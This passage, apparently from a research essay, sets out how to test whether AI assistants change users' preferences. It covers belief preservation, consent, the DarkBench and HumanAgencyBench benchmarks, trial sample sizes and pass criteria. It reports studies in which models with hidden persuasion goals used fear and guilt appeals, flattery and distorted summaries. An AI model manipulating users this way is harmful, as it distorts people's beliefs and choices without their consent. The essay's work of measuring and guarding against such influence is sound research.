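For belief preservation, testers list the factual beliefs that could affect the preference and check each one against the evidence before and after. They also need to measure how much of the preference shift those beliefs explain, which they can do by correcting the false beliefs of a random half of the users. This is better than checking whether the people whose beliefs changed most also changed their preferences most, because people who liked the assistant may have been readier both to believe it and to follow its advice. If the assistant moved everyone's preferences by 0.30 standard deviations and the corrected half then falls back to 0.12, false beliefs were supporting about 60% of the shift, provided the correction did nothing except remove them. This may not hold, since a correction in the conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues pushed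 belief below where it had started.

In their study of emotional support, Shi and colleagues recorded people's choices before assigning partners at random. A trial can measure consent in a similar way. Testers could describe how a month with an assistant might change someone, ask each participant whether they would welcome that change, and then randomly decide who uses the assistant. The most important result would be how much the assistant changes the people who said no.

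To find out whether an influence depends on secrecy, testers can tell a random half of the users beforehand how the influence works. If the effect disappears in that half, it depended on secrecy, and if it remains, disclosure would not protect people from it.

Testers can best measure whether people approve of a change in their preferences when the assistant is absent and after a break from using it. They should ask once before explaining how the change arose and again afterwards. They should also check how effects vary between people and whether people who regret a change can undo it. A preference that fades when someone stops using the assistant may be reversible only for people who are able to stop.

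### Change that happens without an AI

People sometimes answer the same question differently, and a careless tester can mistake this for influence. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. The descriptions covered eight features, including years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. Each person made 60 such choices in a session and could take part in up to five sessions over two weeks. Six of the choices appeared twice in every session, and the researchers shuffled the features and the patients' positions so that people would not recognise the repeats.

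Of the 1,410 people who took part, 404 gave valid answers in at least three sessions. No AI had advised them between sessions, yet they departed from their own usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time on average, depending on the scenario. They were most consistent when nearly all the features favoured one patient and less consistent when the features conflicted.

These percentages understate the problem if a tester asks a question only once before and once after people use the assistant. If everyone departs from their usual answer 20% of the time at random, two answers from the same person will differ 32% of the time ($2 \times 0.2 \times 0.8$). If they depart from it 6% of the time, the two answers will differ 11% of the time. Without a comparison group, the tester could therefore report that an assistant had changed about a third of its users' minds even if it had no effect.

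Keswani and colleagues also fitted a simple model to each person's choices in each session, to estimate how much weight the person gave to each feature. Models from sessions further apart in time tended to be less similar, though the relationship was weak (a correlation of −0.12). Estimating eight weights from 60 choices inevitably produces some error, but this error wouldn't grow with time, so some people's priorities probably drifted.

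Some of this drift was systematic. The researchers sorted the 404 participants into four groups, and in two of them, totaling 196 people, participants tended to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have been getting tired and taking shortcuts, or they may have worked out what they thought mattered. An AI system should probably ignore a change due to tiredness and follow one due to reflection. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone can't show which it was, and that researchers need to collect people's reasons as well.

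A comparison group shows how much people would have changed anyway, on average, but not which of the assistant's users would have. A tester can say that an assistant caused 5% more people to change their minds, but usually can't identify which people those were.

### What existing evaluations cover

Most evaluations of AI influence grade what a model writes. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) sent 660 prompts to 14 models and had three of those models check all the replies for six "dark patterns", including flattery, attempts to befriend the user, and altering the meaning of a text while summarising it. On average, the patterns appeared in 48% of replies, from 13% for flattery to 79% for altered meanings. The researchers designed the prompts to provoke such behaviour, so the figures don't show how common it is in ordinary use. The newest models they tested date from 2024. Each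 test also ended after one reply, whereas an AI companion may take months to influence a user.

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing the conditions discussed here. It scores 25 models on six behaviours, including correcting misinformation, leaving important decisions to the user and avoiding value manipulation, using 3,000 simulated requests. In the value manipulation tests, the user has an eccentric priority, such as a concern with palindromes, that conflicts with an ordinary benefit such as money. A model scores well if it accepts the priority and badly if it steers the user towards the ordinary benefit.

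This mainly tests deference to stated preferences, so it could penalise a model for asking whether the user is sure, which a good friend might do. Averages are also risky, since Anthropic's models supported users' agency most overall but did worst at avoiding value manipulation. Sturgeon and colleagues advise against using the benchmark to rank models.

Neither benchmark can show whether anybody's preferences change. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports a study that tested this. Researchers at Google DeepMind asked 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India for their view on a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. Some participants then discussed it with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of moving them in a particular direction. One version had instructions to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear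 or guilt. Another had the same kind of goal but instructions not to deceive people. The rest of the participants turned over cards with arguments that also favoured one side.

The table gives the percentage of people who changed sides, among those who started on the opposite side from the model or the cards.

| Subject | Cards | Model with a hidden goal | Model also told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
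| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Investment | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Food supplements | 46% | 41% | 55% |

On investments, the model was much more effective than the cards, but on supplements it did better only when instructed to manipulate. A result from one subject is therefore weak evidence about another. Results also differed between countries, especially between India and the other two.

Akbulut and colleagues measured actions as well as opinions, and a change in one did not always come with a change in the other. In the policy study, both versions of the model made people more likely to sign a petition than the cards did, but neither had a clear effect on donations. In the investment study, people became more willing to stake their own bonus, but requests to see a financial adviser did not clearly rise.

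The study also gives a reason to doubt tests that only examine transcripts. In the policy conversations, a model acting as judge found manipulative tactics in 30.3% of replies from the version told to use them and 8.8% of replies from the other version, yet the two versions changed people's minds about equally often. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change, and disparaging other groups with more. The judge was 95% accurate on clear cases but only 57% accurate on a set of difficult ones. Counting tactics is a poor substitute for measuring effects on people, though it is still useful if one objects to the tactics themselves, as many accounts of manipulation do.

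The study has several gaps as a test of the conditions in this debate. It measured opinions only immediately after a single conversation and did not check whether people's factual beliefs had become more or less accurate. Participants rated the model but not their own change of mind. Every version of the model had a goal, so the study can't show how an assistant affects people when nobody has told it to persuade them.

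### Simulated users, paid participants and usage logs

A company can test an assistant using simulated users, paid participants or records of real use. Each is good for something that the others do badly.

| Source | What it is good for | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated users | Testing each new version cheaply, including with requests too risky to try on people | Whether a real person's preferences change |
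| Paid participants | Comparing groups assigned at random, and asking about beliefs, consent and approval | Rare harms, and behaviour when someone's own job or marriage is at stake |
| Usage logs | Rare cases, real decisions and changes in use over time | What would have happened otherwise, and values that users never mention |

Akbulut and colleagues also ran their policy test with a language model playing the user. The judge found manipulative tactics in 64.5% of replies when the model was told to manipulate and 22.3% when it wasn't, more than double the rates with real people. They think this was probably because simulated users behave differently in conversation. The version told to manipulate still used these tactics much more often, so simulated users may be adequate for comparing two versions of a system, even if they give the wrong rate for each.

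In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), from Anthropic and academia, used models to classify 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, or in which users handed over moral judgements or important personal decisions to the model. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle were rated as having moderate or severe potential for this, compared with under 1% of those about software.

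Severe potential to distort beliefs appeared in 0.076% of all conversations, or about 1,140 of the 1.5 million. If 1,500 paid participants each had one conversation, we would expect about one such case. A trial of ordinary size could therefore miss a harm that affects tens of thousands of people on a popular service.

Sharma and colleagues could examine only one conversation at a time and had no record of what users valued beforehand, so they could confirm that a user had acted against their own values only if the user said so in the same conversation. They found no confirmed cases of distorted value judgements in the main sample, but warn that this doesn't show there were none, since someone whose values have changed may not notice or may never mention it.

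They also studied more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average when a conversation had moderate or severe potential to distort their beliefs, judgements or actions, and when they seemed to have actually adopted false beliefs. Users did so less often than average when they had acted on the model's advice and seemed to regret it. Immediate ratings can apparently reveal some harms that people recognise, but not false beliefs, because people who hold false beliefs think they are true. This is the main practical reason to ask people for approval again after explaining what happened.

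A company could invite its real users into a trial, randomly assign those who agree to different versions of its AI, and ask them to fill in questionnaires. The trial would cover decisions that matter to people, but it would leave out users who refuse to take part, who may be the ones most worried about influence.

### How many people a trial needs

Suppose a trial compares the average preferences of two equally large groups. With the usual standards (a two-sided test at the 5% level and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect), the number of people needed in each group is about

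$$n = \frac{2(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2} \approx \frac{15.7}{d^2},$$

where $d$ is the true difference in standard deviations. An effect of 0.4, about what the thinking-partner study found, needs 98 people in each group. An effect of 0.1 needs 1,570. With 50 people in each group, the simplest comparison would detect an effect of 0.4 only about half the time.

Measuring people beforehand reduces these sample sizes. If the correlation between initial and final scores is 0.7, adjusting for the initial scores roughly halves them, to 50 and 800. Unstable answers increase them. If 30% of the variation in scores is noise, a true effect of 0.4 looks like 0.33, and detecting it takes 140 people in each group instead of 98. Asking several similar questions and averaging the answers is often cheaper than recruiting more people.

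An influence bound requires showing that an effect is small, and failing to find a significant difference doesn't show this. Suppose a trial with 50 people in each group finds a difference of 0.1 standard deviations. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.29 to 0.49, so the result is not significant, but the true shift could be nearly half a standard deviation. If a non-significant result were enough to pass, a company could pass by recruiting too few people to detect a shift. For the same reason, a shift that is no longer significant has not necessarily faded.

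The right method is an equivalence test. The testers first state the largest shift they would accept in either direction, and the assistant passes only if the whole 90% confidence interval for the shift lies within those limits. This corresponds to two one-sided tests at the 5% level. The assistant is less likely to pass if the trial has too few participants, so the company has a reason to recruit enough.

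| What the trial has to show | True shift | People in each group |
|---|---|---|
| That there is a shift | 0.4 | 98 |
| That there is a shift | 0.1 | 1,570 |
| That any shift is below 0.2 | 0 | 430 |
| That any shift is below 0.2 | 0.1 | 1,240 |
| That any shift is below 0.1 | 0 | 1,710 |
| That any shift is below 0.1 | 0.05 | 4,950 |

All rows assume an 80% chance of success and no adjustment for initial scores. Proving that an assistant stays under a strict limit requires a large sample, especially if the assistant has a small effect, as most probably do.

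An average can hide large changes in a few people, so testers should also count the people who changed by more than a stated amount. If 5% of the comparison group change that much anyway and the assistant raises this to 10%, about 430 people in each group are enough to detect the difference. Testers can also test whether the spread of scores differs between the groups. These tests can show that the effect was concentrated in a few people, but they can't identify whom the assistant affected.

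### A complete trial

Suppose a company builds an assistant that helps people think through decisions about work, and critics worry that it makes users put their careers ahead of friends and family. The following trial would test the assistant against the main conditions. The thresholds are illustrations, and a real team would have to defend its own.

1. Before recruiting anyone, the testers publish the questions, the comparison groups, the pass criteria and the list of relevant factual beliefs.
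2. Participants say how important their career and their relationships are to them and complete a values questionnaire. They then divide a £20 reward between a careers course and a restaurant voucher for two. They also rate twenty possible decisions, such as taking a promotion that means working weekends.
3. They estimate facts that bear on such decisions, such as what a promotion usually adds to pay in their occupation, and how often people who ask for shorter hours get them.
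4. They read a list of ways in which the assistant might change someone, including becoming more ambitious and becoming less ambitious, and say which changes they would welcome or refuse.
5. The testers assign them at random. One group uses the assistant for a month, another gets a written guide on the same subjects, and a smaller group exchanges messages with a human careers adviser.
6. During the month, users can pause the assistant or tell it to change its approach. The testers record whether this works and, with permission, check a sample of its factual claims.
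7. The day after the month ends, everyone repeats the questions about preferences and facts, and chooses between pairs of the twenty decisions.
8. Nobody uses the assistant for the next four weeks. Everyone then answers the questions again, and an interviewer asks whether they approve of how their priorities have developed. The interviewer explains how each group changed and what seems to have caused it, and asks once more.
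9. Finally, the testers correct any false beliefs for a random half of the participants and measure everyone's preferences one last time.

The group given the written guide is the main baseline. It shows how much people's preferences change from the passage of time, repeated questioning and information alone. Comparison with the adviser group shows whether the assistant changes preferences more than a human in the same job would.

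With 1,250 people in each of the assistant and guide groups at the end, the 90% interval around the average shift extends about 0.07 standard deviations either side. Advisers are expensive, so their group can be smaller. With 300 people in it, the interval for the adviser comparison extends about 0.11 either side. If only 39% of participants finished, as in the month-long ChatGPT study, the testers would have to recruit about 7,200 people to end with 2,800. They should also try to get final answers from people who stopped using the assistant, since otherwise the results would leave out those who quit because they disliked its influence.

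| Condition | The assistant passes if |
|---|---|
| Deference to starting preferences | By the ratings that people gave at the start, users' choices score no more than 0.1 standard deviations below the guide group's |
| Reflective endorsement | After the break, at least 80% of users approve, both before and after hearing how the change arose |
| Influence bound | On every measure of preference, the average shift relative to the guide group is below 0.2 standard deviations, and the share of people who change by more than one standard deviation is less than 5 points higher |
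| Belief preservation, weak form | For each listed fact, users' average squared error is no more than 0.02 above the guide group's |
| Consent | Among people who said they would refuse a change, the average shift in that direction is below 0.2 standard deviations, relative to similar people in the guide group |
| Self-determination | At least 90% of users who tried to pause or redirect the assistant succeeded |
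| Reversibility | After the break, users who want their earlier priorities back are, on average, within 0.2 standard deviations of where they started |

The reversibility criterion is the weakest, because the people who want their old priorities back are self-selected and no group is exactly comparable with them. For the endorsement criterion, testers should also report how many people in the guide group approved of their own changes, because people tend to approve of whatever they now prefer. Testers can apply the strict form of belief preservation to the same data by checking whether beliefs changed at all. They can't apply ParetoUD fully, because some of the selves with a veto never come into existence.

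### Reporting results that conflict

Each criterion should have three possible results. The assistant passes if the whole confidence interval meets the criterion and fails if the whole interval violates it. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive. If the limit is 0.2 and the interval extends 0.07 either side of the average, an average shift of 0.10 is a pass and one of 0.30 is a failure. Testers should report a shift of 0.15 as inconclusive, not as a pass.

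Inconclusive results will be common. If an assistant that deserved to pass had an 80% chance of passing each of the seven criteria, and the results were independent, it would pass all seven only about 21% of the time. Raising that to 80% would require about a 97% chance on each criterion, and therefore a larger trial or more precise measurements.

The testers should publish all seven results with their intervals and should not combine them into a score, which would hide how serious each failure is. Suppose one assistant gives people accurate information about long working hours and shifts their preferences 0.30 standard deviations towards friends and family. It fails only the influence bound. Another assistant exaggerates what promotions pay and fails only the criterion about beliefs. Both pass six criteria out of seven, but most people would regard the second failure as more serious.

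When results conflict, the report should describe the conflict in words. For the honest assistant, it might say that users moved further than the limit allows, but that their beliefs became more accurate and most had said beforehand that they would welcome such a change. The report should also give separate results for each baseline, country and group of users.

Before the trial, a company or regulator can state which failures would block the assistant's release and which would only lead to further study. For example, it might treat false beliefs as disqualifying, and a large but welcome shift in preferences as a reason to repeat the trial over a longer period. Publishing these criteria in advance makes it harder to dismiss a failed condition as unimportant once the results are in.

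Such a trial takes at least two months, by which time the developer may have replaced the model, so it would be too slow to repeat for every update. The developer could instead run the full trial when it introduces a new kind of assistant or gives an existing one memory, and check smaller updates with simulated users and short experiments. This works only if the quick tests predict the results of the full trial. Akbulut and colleagues' finding about manipulative tactics is a reason to check that they do before relying on them.
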